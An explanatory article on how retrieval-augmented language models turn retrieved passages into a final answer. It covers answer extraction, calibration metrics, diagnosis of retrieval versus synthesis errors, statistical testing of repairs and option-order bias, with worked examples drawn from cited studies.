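# How retrieval-augmented language models turn evidence into a final answer, and why the answer can contradict it

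## How a language model turns retrieved passages into an answer

A retrieval-augmented language model receives passages found by a search before it answers a question. The search may run over Wikipedia, a medical reference site, a company's own files or the open web. The model's stored knowledge, meaning what it can answer from its weights alone, dates from training and is hard to correct, while a collection of documents is easier to update and a reader can check it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG. The closest earlier systems copied answers out of the text they found, but the system in this paper wrote its own, so it could give an answer that did not appear word for word in any passage.

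A language model can give a wrong answer even when the search succeeds. One of the radiology cases in *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) concerns a 15-year-old boy with frequent nosebleeds whose spine X-rays, taken for scoliosis, show a nodule in the right lung. The study gave each of 25 language models four diagnoses to choose from and the same report compiled from the reference site Radiopaedia. The correct diagnosis is a pulmonary varix, a widened vein in the lung. The report described a varix with no direct connection between artery and vein, but all 25 models chose pulmonary arteriovenous malformation, which is defined by such a connection.

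The guess is understandable, because nosebleeds and these malformations occur together in an inherited disorder of the blood vessels. A radiologist who answered the question unaided made the same mistake, then corrected it after reading the report. The models made the mistake even though they had the report from the start.

Every model received the same text, so a bad search by any one of them cannot explain the error. It arose in the final step, when the model settles on one answer after retrieval. Newer models still make collective errors. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave identical reports to 34 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a few questions, at least four in five models chose the same wrong option, though the report itself may have been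 misleading in those cases.

### From the question to the prompt

The process starts with a query, which is sometimes just the question but often a rewritten version of it. In the radiology study, a separate model reduced the boy's case to keywords such as "frequent nosebleeds" and "incidental right middle lobe nodule", so that the search would match the clinical content and not stock phrases like "What is the most likely diagnosis?"

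Whole documents are awkward to search and take a lot of computation to read, so the system cuts them into chunks beforehand. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers, produces a vector d for each chunk, and another produces a vector q for the query. The retriever scores each chunk by the inner product of d and q, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way, and passes on the highest-scoring few, often five or ten. A high-scoring chunk can still be unhelpful, because it can share the query's keywords but miss its intent. Many systems then rerank the chunks. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a pipeline of chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation, in which the reranker reorders the retrieved chunks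 by relevance and passes only some of them to the language model.

The surviving chunks are the passages. What happens to them next has changed since 2020. In one of the two original designs the generator worked through the question with one passage at a time, and the system then added up the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is an answer, and z runs over the retrieved passages. The first factor is the retriever's weight for the passage, and the second is the probability of the answer given that passage. If two passages have weights 0.8 and 0.2, and the answer has probability 0.9 given the first and 0.1 given the second, its total probability is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, where each term is one passage's contribution.

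Systems now commonly paste all the passages into one prompt, together with the question and any options, and no longer give each passage an explicit weight. How much each passage counts depends on the model's internal processing. *MedJudgeRAG* (Seo, Cho and Kim, 2026) writes the multiple-choice version as p_θ(a | q, O, D), the probability of answer a given the question q, the set of options O and the retrieved documents D, for a model with parameters θ. The passages enter through D and stored knowledge enters through θ, but nothing in the expression gives D priority. A developer may intend the passages to override the model's memory, but whether they do depends on θ. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) notes that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training.

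A language model may write out some reasoning before it answers. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The reasoning therefore affects the final answer by adding to the model's input. It can lead the model to use a passage it had neglected, but it can also commit the model early to a bad conclusion, which the final answer then follows.

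Some systems prescribe the form of this reasoning. Seo and colleagues train a model to write a verdict on each option, stating whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or is insufficient. If an option has support, the model chooses it. If none has support but some are contradicted, the model eliminates those and uses stored knowledge to reason over the rest. If the evidence is insufficient for every option, the model relies on stored knowledge alone. In the case of the boy's nodule, a correct verdict of "contradicted" would have removed the arteriovenous malformation from the list. However, the model can get a verdict wrong, just as it can an answer.

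### Scoring the options

At each position a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. For a multiple-choice question the options carry labels, usually the letters A to D, and each letter is itself a token. So there is a quick way to get an answer: look up the logits of the four labels at the point where the answer should begin, and ignore everything else in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

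p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of label i and the sum runs over all the labels on offer.

Take an invented question whose retrieved passages plainly support option B. The model's logits are as follows.

| Label | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.557 |
| B | 1.4 | 4.055 | 0.306 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.221 | 0.092 |
| D | -0.5 | 0.607 | 0.046 |

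The exponentials add up to 13.272, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. A has the highest probability, so the model answers A.

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A's logit is 0.6 higher than B's, which makes A exp(0.6) ≈ 1.82 times as probable, and adding 5 to all four logits would not change this. The passages may therefore have had a real effect without changing the answer. Suppose B's logit was -1.0 before the passages went into the prompt and 1.4 afterwards. That is a big shift towards the answer the evidence supports, but B's logit is still 0.6 below A's.

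An engineer who sees only the four final probabilities also cannot tell why A leads. The cause could be stored knowledge, a misread passage, or label bias, which is a preference for an option because of its letter or position. Engineers can try to estimate label bias and subtract it before choosing an answer.

The example assumes that the system always picks the most probable label. If it instead samples a label according to the probabilities in the table, it will pick B about three times in ten, so the same model with the same passages will be right on some runs and wrong on most.

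### Reading the answer from text

The alternative is to let the model write its answer and then extract the letter. Seo and colleagues extract it with a regular expression, a pattern-matching rule that searches the generated text for the chosen option. Other researchers ask a second model which option the text gives.

Scoring a model's first token can give a different answer from reading its written response. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. First, the most likely first token may not be an answer label. If the model is about to write "I believe the answer is A", that token is "I", and ranking the four letters means ranking tokens that the model was unlikely to produce at that position. Second, the first token may match a label without being the model's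 answer. In "A possible answer could be C", the opening "A" is an article, but a system that scores first tokens records A even though the written answer is C. *My Answer is C* (2024) and *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) examine this mismatch and recommend inspecting the written answer.

The model often determines which method can be used, because label scores require access to its token probabilities. Anyone running an open model has these, but only some hosted models provide them. When *MORABLES* (2025) compared the methods, OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, which in practice was enough to cover the labels. Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models in the comparison did not offer the feature. Label scores are also harder to use with models that reason at length, since their first token begins the reasoning and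 has little to do with the choice. Extracting the answer from the generated text can fail too. The model may name two letters, or run out of space before it names any, and the extraction rule then returns either a guess or no answer.

Many questions have no listed options, so the candidate answers come from the passages or from the model's memory. The model still has to select one, and this step fails in much the same way. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that was given a passage containing the answer to "Who directed Schindler's List?" It took the wrong name from the passage and answered "Liam Neeson", the film's lead actor.

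### Correct answers and supported answers

So far "wrong" has covered two different faults: being incorrect and being unsupported. An answer is correct if it matches the reference answer, which the test set counts as right. It is supported if the passages in the prompt give good grounds for it. An answer can have either property without the other, and a system that needs repair may have either fault.

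Three of the four combinations come from Wind and colleagues' radiology questions. The fourth draws on *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026), which pairs each health question with one accurate web page and one misleading one.

| | Passages support the answer | Passages do not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | The passages match a patient's chest-wall tumour, and the model names it correctly. | The search finds nothing relevant, but the model recognises bone cement that has travelled to the lungs. |
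| **Answer is wrong** | The only page supplied calls vaping harmless, and the model answers that it is. | The report excludes an arteriovenous malformation, and the model chooses it. |

Answers in the top right cell count as correct on any accuracy table, but they fail a user who wants to check them against their sources. The model answered from memory in these cases, and answering from memory also caused the error about the boy's nodule.

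Cases in the bottom left cell arise in two ways. In the vaping case, the passage is false. But *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (2026) stresses that a true passage can also support the wrong answer. If the question is who directed the 1998 version of *Psycho*, an accurate passage on the 1960 film strongly supports Alfred Hitchcock, but the correct answer is Gus Van Sant. Hitchcock is a near-miss, a candidate that meets some of the question's requirements (he directed a film called *Psycho*) but fails another (the year).

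The bottom right cell also needs splitting. If the search found nothing useful and the model guessed wrong, the search probably needs fixing. If the prompt contained evidence for the right answer and the model still answered wrongly, that is a synthesis failure, which some papers call a composition failure and Wind and colleagues count as hallucination. Synthesis failures can also fall in the bottom left cell. If a model is given both pages on vaping and follows the misleading one, its answer has some support even though the prompt also contained evidence for the right answer. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these cases, so counting synthesis failures requires a separate test.

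### Measuring confidence

In the invented example, the model answers A with probability 0.557, which can serve as its confidence. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 0.7 confidence, about 70% of them are right. If a model gives ten answers at 0.9 confidence and six are right, its accuracy is 0.6, which is 0.3 below its confidence.

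Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages such gaps. Han and colleagues sort answers into ten bins of equal width by confidence, take the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and weight each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. For the ten answers above, which all sit in one bin, ECE is 0.3. Add ten more answers given at 0.6, again with six right. Their gap is zero, and the ECE for all twenty is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

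The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Among the ten answers at 0.9, each of the six right ones contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the four wrong ones contributes 0.9² = 0.81. The mean is (0.06 + 3.24) / 10 = 0.33. The ten answers at 0.6 score 0.24, which may seem harsh given their perfect calibration. But the Brier score also penalises a model for failing to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and a model that puts 0.6 on everything has not told them apart at all. (Another version of the score sums the squared differences over every option. With B correct, the invented example scores 0.31 on the version used here and 0.80 on the other, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.)

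AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only this ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three correct answers have confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The correct answer has higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.6 and 0.7), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The twenty answers from before have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because the model was right six times in ten at both confidence levels.

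Halving every confidence score doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on ranking, but it can make calibration much worse. AUROC matters more for a system that declines to answer its least certain questions, while calibration matters more for a doctor who reads "90% sure" and needs that number to be accurate. Neither measure considers the passages, so a correct answer from memory scores the same as an equally confident one that the evidence establishes.

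## Finding out whether the last step caused the error

A wrong answer can come from any of three errors. In a retrieval error, the search doesn't find the evidence. In a selection error, the search finds the evidence but it doesn't reach the final prompt, perhaps because a reranker cut the chunk or the system didn't open the page. In a synthesis failure, the evidence is in the prompt and the model still answers wrongly. These errors need largely different repairs. A better search index won't help if the model misreads the passages it already has, nor will retraining the model help if the document is missing from the collection.

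### The tests, in order

The first thing to check is the closed-book answer, which is the model's answer to the same question with no passages. Suppose a system has answered "Alfred Hitchcock" to the question about the 1998 *Psycho*. If the closed-book answer is "Gus Van Sant", adding the passages turned a right answer into a wrong one. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, tested eleven models and found that, on average, 6.7% of the answers they had right closed-book became wrong with retrieval. The rate ranged from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large. The misleading rate is a related measure that uses evidence researchers have altered on purpose. If the closed-book answer is also "Hitchcock", the mistake may predate the passages, and the question is why they didn't correct it. The closed-book question should be asked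 more than once, since a model with four options to choose from will sometimes guess right.

The engineer next looks for the evidence in the logs. It may be in the search results, the pages the system opened, and the final prompt. These can differ a good deal when the system is a search agent, which is a language model that writes its own queries, chooses what to read and decides when to stop. Many agents see a short snippet of each result and then open whole pages. The agent in *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead sees each page's title, section headings and a 25-token snippet, and then fetches a single named section. It used fewer tokens and was more accurate than the usual design, but it can fetch the wrong section of the right page. A log that lists only page addresses would not show that mistake, so the engineer needs the exact text that the model received.

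The next step is to rerun the question with only the passages that establish the answer. If the model still gets it wrong, it fails at synthesis even under easy conditions, unless the reference answer is mistaken. If the model now gets it right, the search isn't necessarily to blame, because the rerun both added whatever was missing and removed irrelevant text. Adding only the missing passage to the original prompt separates these two effects. If nothing was missing from that prompt, the irrelevant text is probably the cause.

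The final test is to remove or replace one passage at a time and see whether the answer changes. If "Hitchcock" disappears when the passage on the 1960 film is removed, the model was relying on that passage. If "Hitchcock" remains, it may come from stored knowledge or another passage with the same content. When two passages both cover the 1960 film, removing either one may change nothing even though together they determine the answer, so near-copies should be removed together.

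Replacing a passage with an irrelevant one of the same length is often a cleaner test than removing it, because the other passages stay in position. An engineer can also edit the passage on the 1998 film to name an invented director. The model will give the invented name if it answers from the passage rather than from memory.

Comparing label scores, when they are available, is also useful because passages can shift them without changing the answer, as in the earlier example with four logits.

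The type of error depends on how far the evidence got. It is a retrieval error if the evidence never appeared in the search results, a selection error if it appeared there but not in the final prompt, and a synthesis failure if it was in the prompt. It also helps to record the result with ideal evidence, because a model that never received the right passage might have misread it anyway. In that case, a better search would turn a retrieval error into a synthesis failure without improving accuracy.

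### Eleven models with ideal evidence

Astaraki and colleagues applied the closed-book and ideal-evidence tests to 1,186 chemistry questions. Each question takes one to four hops. A hop is a fact that the next step of reasoning depends on, such as the identity of a compound whose properties the model must then look up. The questions come with the paragraphs they were generated from, so the ideal evidence is known. The eleven models tested are from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

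Every model answered under three conditions. Average accuracy was 37.2% closed-book and 69.1% when the model received all the supporting paragraphs at once, with no distractors. In the third condition, the model ran up to five searches of its own, and after each one it wrote a partial answer and decided whether to continue. Average accuracy in that condition was 80.9%.

All eleven models did better with evidence they had to find than with perfect evidence given to them, by between 2.7 points (Mistral Large) and 25.6 points (GPT-4o). This is odd if perfect evidence is supposed to set the upper limit on performance. The length of the evidence can't be the main reason, since the paragraphs average 188 tokens and even a four-hop question comes with only about 750 tokens.

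Much of the explanation is that the models had more room to reason in the search condition. GPT-4o wrote an average of 449 tokens there, but only ten with ideal evidence, which is just the answer. As a control, Astaraki and colleagues gave three of the models the ideal evidence again and told them to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Ideal evidence | Ideal evidence plus reasoning | Own searches |
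|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

The instruction to reason closes between 78% and 85% of the gap. Astaraki and colleagues credit the remaining three or four points to staging, in which the evidence arrives in pieces and each new query builds on the last partial answer. They note that the standard Claude model wrote more in the control (910 tokens) than when it searched (715) but still scored lower, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. But the searching models also had up to 18 passages in context by the last step, and some of these may have stated the needed facts more clearly than the original paragraphs did.

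GPT-4o failed on 44% of the questions when it had to answer at once and on 22% when it could reason first. An ideal-evidence test that forbade reasoning would therefore have doubled GPT-4o's apparent rate of synthesis failure.

The results also reduce the concern that models missed questions because the reference answers were mistaken. All eleven models missed the same 73 questions with ideal evidence, but only 21 questions were missed by every model in the search condition. At least 52 of the 73 therefore had a reference answer that some model could reach.

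### Three failure rates from the same runs

Astaraki and colleagues then examined the wrong answers from the search condition. They call an error a composition failure if the correct entity or claim was somewhere in the retrieved text but the model chose a different entity, gave a vague paraphrase, or merged several entities into one claim. A language model made these judgements using a written auditing prompt. On average, 87.3% of wrong answers were composition failures, including 193 of GPT-4o's 214 wrong answers and 163 of GPT-5's 227.

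Astaraki and colleagues conclude that nearly nine in ten failures come from the model's reasoning rather than the reach of its search, but they define reasoning failures broadly.

Under this definition, evidence counts if it was retrieved at any step, but the system carried forward at most two passages from each earlier search. If a passage was found in the first search and dropped before the last one, the error is still classed as a composition failure, though it would be a selection error under the tests above. The definition also requires only the final answer's entity, not the facts that link it to the question.

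A stricter count, which requires the search to have covered every hop, gives 58.6%. The appendix describes this figure as the percentage of incorrect answers for which the search had covered every hop. The main text is less clear, since it mentions both restricting the analysis to perfect retrieval and a rate "across all errors". On either reading, the denominator contains only wrong answers, so the figure is not how often models fail when retrieval is perfect.

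A model's failure rate when it has the documents is the share of all its answers, right and wrong, that are wrong. Elsewhere, Astaraki and colleagues report that on questions the models couldn't answer closed-book, accuracy was 77.9% when the search covered every hop, which gives a failure rate of 22.1%. Accuracy fell to 49.2% when the search missed at least one hop. The 87.3% and 58.6% figures come from the same set of runs, but only the 22.1% is a failure rate in the ordinary sense.

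Under the auditing prompt, a hop counts as "covered" if a retrieved snippet or the query itself clearly mentions the hop's key entity, which is a loose standard. The grading, however, can be strict. In one case the reference answer was "uranium chemistry" and the model answered "actinide chemistry", a broader field that includes it, and this was counted as a composition failure.

Some of the worst results came from runs that settled on a close but wrong answer, which Astaraki and colleagues call a distractor latch. One question was which class of ligands works alongside a certain group of phosphorus compounds. An early search found a sentence naming both the phosphorus compounds and the correct answer, N-heterocyclic carbenes. Later searches returned many pages about phosphines, and the model answered "phosphine ligands", the group already described in the question.

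On questions that the models got wrong without retrieval, accuracy was 84.8% in runs without such a latch and 30.9% in runs with one. This 53.9-point difference probably overstates how much latches reduce accuracy, because hard questions make both latches and wrong answers more likely. The auditor also identified latches by comparing the retrieved text with the correct path, so labelling a run as having a latch is already close to judging that it went wrong.

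### Why other studies give other shares

*FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) reports a much more even split. Its system turns a question into a checklist of facts, judges whether the evidence covers the list, and searches again if it doesn't. A language model proposed categories for 200 of the system's errors, and human experts checked them. Retrieval accounted for 32.5% of the errors. Another 31.0% were generation errors, in which the final model had the correct evidence but still gave a flawed answer. A further 24.5% arose when the system assessed its evidence, and 12.0% when it wrote queries or filtered results.

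The definitions matter most for the 24.5%. Some of these errors were misreadings of a document, such as a muddled family tree, and others were decisions to stop searching too early. In a study with only two categories, counting them all as synthesis failures would raise the synthesis share to 55.5%, and counting them all as retrieval errors would raise the retrieval share to 57.0%.

The overall split of errors between steps also depends on the mix of questions, even when the system stays the same. Aghajani Asl and colleagues drew their errors equally from four test sets. On TriviaQA, which asks for single, often obscure facts, retrieval caused 47% of the errors. On the three multi-hop sets, mistakes in assessing the evidence caused 28% to 32%.

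At the other extreme, *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* reports that a model with 7 billion parameters, given a passage containing the answer, correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had missed without a passage. Models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 12.8% and 10.0%. The failure rates are 85.4%, 87.2% and 90.0%. These are percentages of all the questions retried, including those answered correctly, so they are comparable to the 22.1% from chemistry, not the 87.3%. The models here are far smaller, which must explain a lot of the difference. The scoring also explains some of it, because an answer had to match the reference exactly. Accepting wordier correct answers raises the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 14.6% to about 21%.

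The study also defined an ideal passage too loosely. It searched 500,000 Wikipedia passages for one that contained the answer as a string of text, but such a passage may not help answer the question. For example, "Gus Van Sant's *Good Will Hunting* came out in 1997" contains the answer to the question about *Psycho*, but nobody could answer the question from it.

Half of the study's original questions came from HotpotQA, where the answer usually depends on facts from more than one article. Refusals made up 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures, and if the passage only mentioned the answer in passing, refusing was correct. Dropping the 15% of passages with the lowest scores changed the results by no more than a point, so poor passages probably don't explain all the failures. Still, a failure on this test could mean either that the model ignored the evidence or that it had none to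 use.

### When the evidence is sufficient

Joren and colleagues propose a better test in *Sufficient Context* (2024). They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. A person or a judging model can decide this without knowing the reference answer, so the test also works on questions from real users.

To diagnose the error, the judge should read the question and the exact final prompt, but not the model's answer. The judge may find that two passages together are sufficient to answer the question, although neither is alone. For example, if one passage says that Vince Vaughn played Norman Bates in the 1998 *Psycho*, and another says that he played Bates for Gus Van Sant, a reader can infer that Van Sant directed the film.

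Searching for the answer string can also miss good evidence. In one of the generation errors in *FAIR-RAG*, the model answered "1922" when the correct answer was a decade. A passage that gives the year is enough to work out "1920s", but a search for "1920s" wouldn't find it.

Passages can be sufficient for a wrong answer, as with the web page that calls vaping harmless, so a complete diagnosis also requires checking which answer they support. If they are sufficient for the reference answer and the model gives another, there is good reason to call the error a synthesis failure. If they are insufficient, the error comes from an earlier step, even when the right words appear somewhere in the prompt.

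### Failed runs by search agents

This split is harder to apply to search agents, because their reasoning decides what they search for next. For *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by eight open-weight models. Four of the researchers divided up the runs and labelled each with a single root cause, the earliest mistake that led to the failure. The largest category, at 27.2%, was mishandling candidate answers, for example by settling on one that fitted only the most striking clues. In 22.8% of the runs, the agent never looked for a decisive piece of evidence, and in 19.1% it accepted a candidate that broke an explicit requirement of the question.

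The correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25.0% of the failed runs, although Liang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is using evidence rather than retrieving it. In some of the other failed runs, the text may have contained the answer under another name, but in many it did not contain the answer at all, so a better final step could not have found it there.

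Both results can be true. An agent that settles on the wrong person early in a run may spend the rest of it reading about that person. This is a reasoning error if classified by its earliest cause, but a retrieval error if classified by what is in the final prompt. The second classification is the relevant one for an engineer considering replacing only the final step, so the 25.0% is more informative for that decision than the 77.2% of runs whose root cause lay outside search coverage.

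Liang and colleagues also left out runs that an annotator couldn't diagnose from the log, including those where the search engine returned nothing useful throughout. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removes some retrieval failures from the total. Their labels also confirm that the string test is weak, because 12.4% of the runs where the agent never looked for the decisive evidence contained the correct answer word for word.

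Comparing agents by their shares of failures can also mislead. Missing evidence caused 29% to 33% of failures among the agents that searched least, and 16% to 19% among those that searched most. Because the shares add up to 100%, the other categories together must make up a larger share for the agents that searched most. An agent that searches more may therefore appear to have a bigger problem with mishandling candidates, even if it mishandles them no more often than an agent that searches less.

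A mistake in a failed run may not have caused the failure. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, annotated 2,790 runs by agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found harmful errors in 36.9% of the runs that ended in a correct answer. Retrieval was frequent, but its error rate per occurrence was much lower than that of making decisions or finalising the answer. Runs with the most common fault, a gap in the evidence, failed less often than runs with some rarer faults, such as skipping a check. To show that a particular mistake mattered, someone has to correct it and rerun the agent from that point.

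### Tracing evidence to the answer

A graph can make a long run easier to follow. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns the log of a single run into an attribution graph, which records where each part of the answer came from. Each query forms a node together with the results and pages it led to. The original question, the final answer and the model's prior knowledge are also nodes. When something found by one query contributes to a later query or to the answer, an arrow runs from the first node to the second. If a fact in the answer has no visible source, its arrow comes from the prior knowledge node.

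A language model draws most of these arrows. Sang and colleagues compared its arrows with those in 100 graphs annotated by people and obtained an F1 score of 0.86. A score of 1 would mean that the model found every arrow and added no false ones.

They then applied the method to 1,350 runs by five agents and found three patterns that go with wrong answers:

- The support is fragmented. When each clue depends on the one before, successful runs tend to have one main chain of evidence, while failed runs scatter it over side branches.
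- Requirements get lost. The agent may search for the year mentioned in the question, but nothing from that search contributes to the answer.
- Facts from memory enter the answer without any search to confirm them.

A score that combines the three separates each agent's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. Language models that judged the raw logs did worse. Some wrong answers still scored well because the agent had built a coherent chain of evidence to the wrong target, and a tidy graph doesn't reveal these near-misses.

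These graphs show how text passes from one step to the next, but not the computation inside the model. If the right passage was in the final prompt and no arrow leads from it to the answer, the engineer knows that the model didn't visibly use it, but not why. The engineer can get stronger evidence about causes by removing or replacing passages and observing how the answer changes.

### Judging a repair

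Once a repair is ready to test, the old and new versions should answer the same questions from the same stored passages. If the new version runs its own searches, any improvement could come from better passages rather than a better final step. The next task is to count how many results improved and how many got worse.

Suppose there are 500 questions and the old version gets 300 right. The repair makes 60 answers newly right and 35 newly wrong.

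| | Right after repair | Wrong after repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 265 | 35 | 300 |
| **Wrong before** | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| **Total** | 325 | 175 | 500 |

The net gain is 25 questions, or 5 points. McNemar's test asks whether this could easily be chance. It ignores the 405 questions whose result stayed the same, since they don't favour either version. If the repair made no real difference, the other 95 should split about evenly between newly right and newly wrong. With b newly right and c newly wrong, the statistic is

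(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 35)² / 95 = 6.58

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. In other words, if the repair had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a hundred tries. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from roughly 1 to 9 points.

Pairing makes a large difference to the p-value, which would be about 0.10 if we treated the two totals, 300 and 325, as results from separate sets of questions. Unlike the net gain, the paired counts also show that the system now gets 35 questions wrong that it used to get right. In a medical system, those new errors might be reason enough to reject the repair.

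In the chemistry study, for example, Mistral Large used its own searches to answer 13.8% of the questions, about 164, that it had failed both closed-book and with ideal evidence. Its net gain over ideal evidence was only about 33 questions, so it must have lost at least 131 that it had answered correctly with ideal evidence. With those counts, the statistic is 33² / 295, or about 3.7, which gives a p-value just above 0.05. If more answers changed in both directions, the evidence for a real gain would be weaker still.

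Testing a repair only on past failures is common, but it makes the repair look better than it is, because the test includes no correct answers that could become wrong. Liang and colleagues gave the agent Kimi-K2.6 written advice on 213 of its failed runs and let it resume each from the point of the mistake. It then answered 37 of them correctly. Starting again without advice fixed 20, so the advice accounts for at most 17 of the corrections. When a system is in use, its wrong answers aren't identified in advance, so it would have to apply the advice to the correct ones as well.

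The threshold for significance should also be stricter when more repairs are tried. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* makes 24 comparisons with McNemar's test, so it lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.002. The p-value of 0.01 in the worked case would not meet that threshold. A p-value of 0.003 that the paper describes as significant also wouldn't meet it, unless that figure already includes the correction. An engineer who has tried several repairs can avoid needing a stricter threshold by choosing the best repair on one set of questions and testing it once on another.

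## Errors from option labels, option order and answer format

Some wrong answers look like synthesis failures but have little to do with the evidence. The model may tend to choose the letter A whichever option it labels, or the program that reads the reply may record the wrong letter. These causes are the easiest to test, because an engineer only needs to reorder the options, rerun the question with the same passages, and read some of the replies.

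Suppose the question about the 1998 *Psycho* has four options, with Alfred Hitchcock as A, Gus Van Sant as B, and two other directors as C and D. The passages support Van Sant, but at least five faults can still lead the system to record a wrong letter.

| Fault | What happens |
|---|---|
| Letter preference | The model favours "A", whichever director it stands for. |
| Position preference | The model favours the first option in the list, even if its label is D. |
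| Binding failure | The model settles on the right text but attaches the wrong letter, as in "C. Gus Van Sant". |
| Contradictory letter | The model reasons that Van Sant directed the film, then answers "A. Alfred Hitchcock". |
| Parser error | The model replies "B", but the program that reads the reply records A. |

Label bias can be a preference for a letter or for a position, and the two are hard to tell apart because A normally comes first. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, discuss both in a task that resembles retrieval, where a model compares labelled résumés with a job posting. They point out that the task needs labels because the model can't repeat a whole résumé as its answer.

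Most published measurements of these errors come from multiple-choice questions without retrieved passages, so the errors may differ in size in a retrieval system. Passages that clearly favour one option probably reduce label bias. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, found that answers changed with option order mainly when the model's two leading options were close in probability. Good evidence should widen the gap between those options, but weak or mixed evidence may not.

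### Moving the correct option

To measure label bias, take a set of questions with known answers and run each one four times, with the correct option at A, then B, then C, then D. Then compare the accuracy at each position k:

gap = max_k accuracy_k − min_k accuracy_k

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found that moving the correct answers to a different option could greatly change a model's score on MMLU, an exam benchmark that covers 57 subjects. Llama-30B scored 68.2% when every correct answer was at A and 41.2% when every one was at D. Falcon-40B-Instruct showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38.3% at A and 69.1% at D. These differences can change which model scores higher. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Llama-30B by 14 points in the original order but lost by 3 when every correct answer was at A.

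Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, placed the correct answers only in positions that Claude 3 Haiku rarely chose. The model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3%.

Individual answers can be unstable even when the gap is near zero. If a model leans towards A on a quarter of the questions and towards B, C and D on a quarter each, the effects can cancel. Ok and colleagues therefore also measure the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the model chooses a different text as the options rotate through the positions. A model that always answers A has a flip rate of 100%, because A holds a different text each time. An engineer can measure the flip rate without reference answers, so it can be measured on questions from real users.

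The same rotation helps find the cause of a single wrong answer. If the model keeps choosing A, it is following the letter or the position, but if it keeps choosing Hitchcock wherever that option appears, the cause is something else, perhaps stored knowledge or the passage on the 1960 film.

To separate letter preference from position preference, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the option letters, so that B might label the first option, and in another test removed them, so that the model had to choose a text. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four answer positions was 5.5 points with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with none. Letters therefore mattered far more than positions for this model. Some other models, including Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, remained markedly biased without letters. Removing the letters also usually lowered accuracy,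 so it is a poor general fix.

### Gaps in newer models

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Li, Li and colleagues ran the same test on eight newer models. These ranged from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and included GPT-5.2. In English they used the whole MMLU test set of about 14,000 questions, placing the correct answer at each of the four positions in turn. In Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish they used 1,425 questions per language. The tests did not include retrieved passages.

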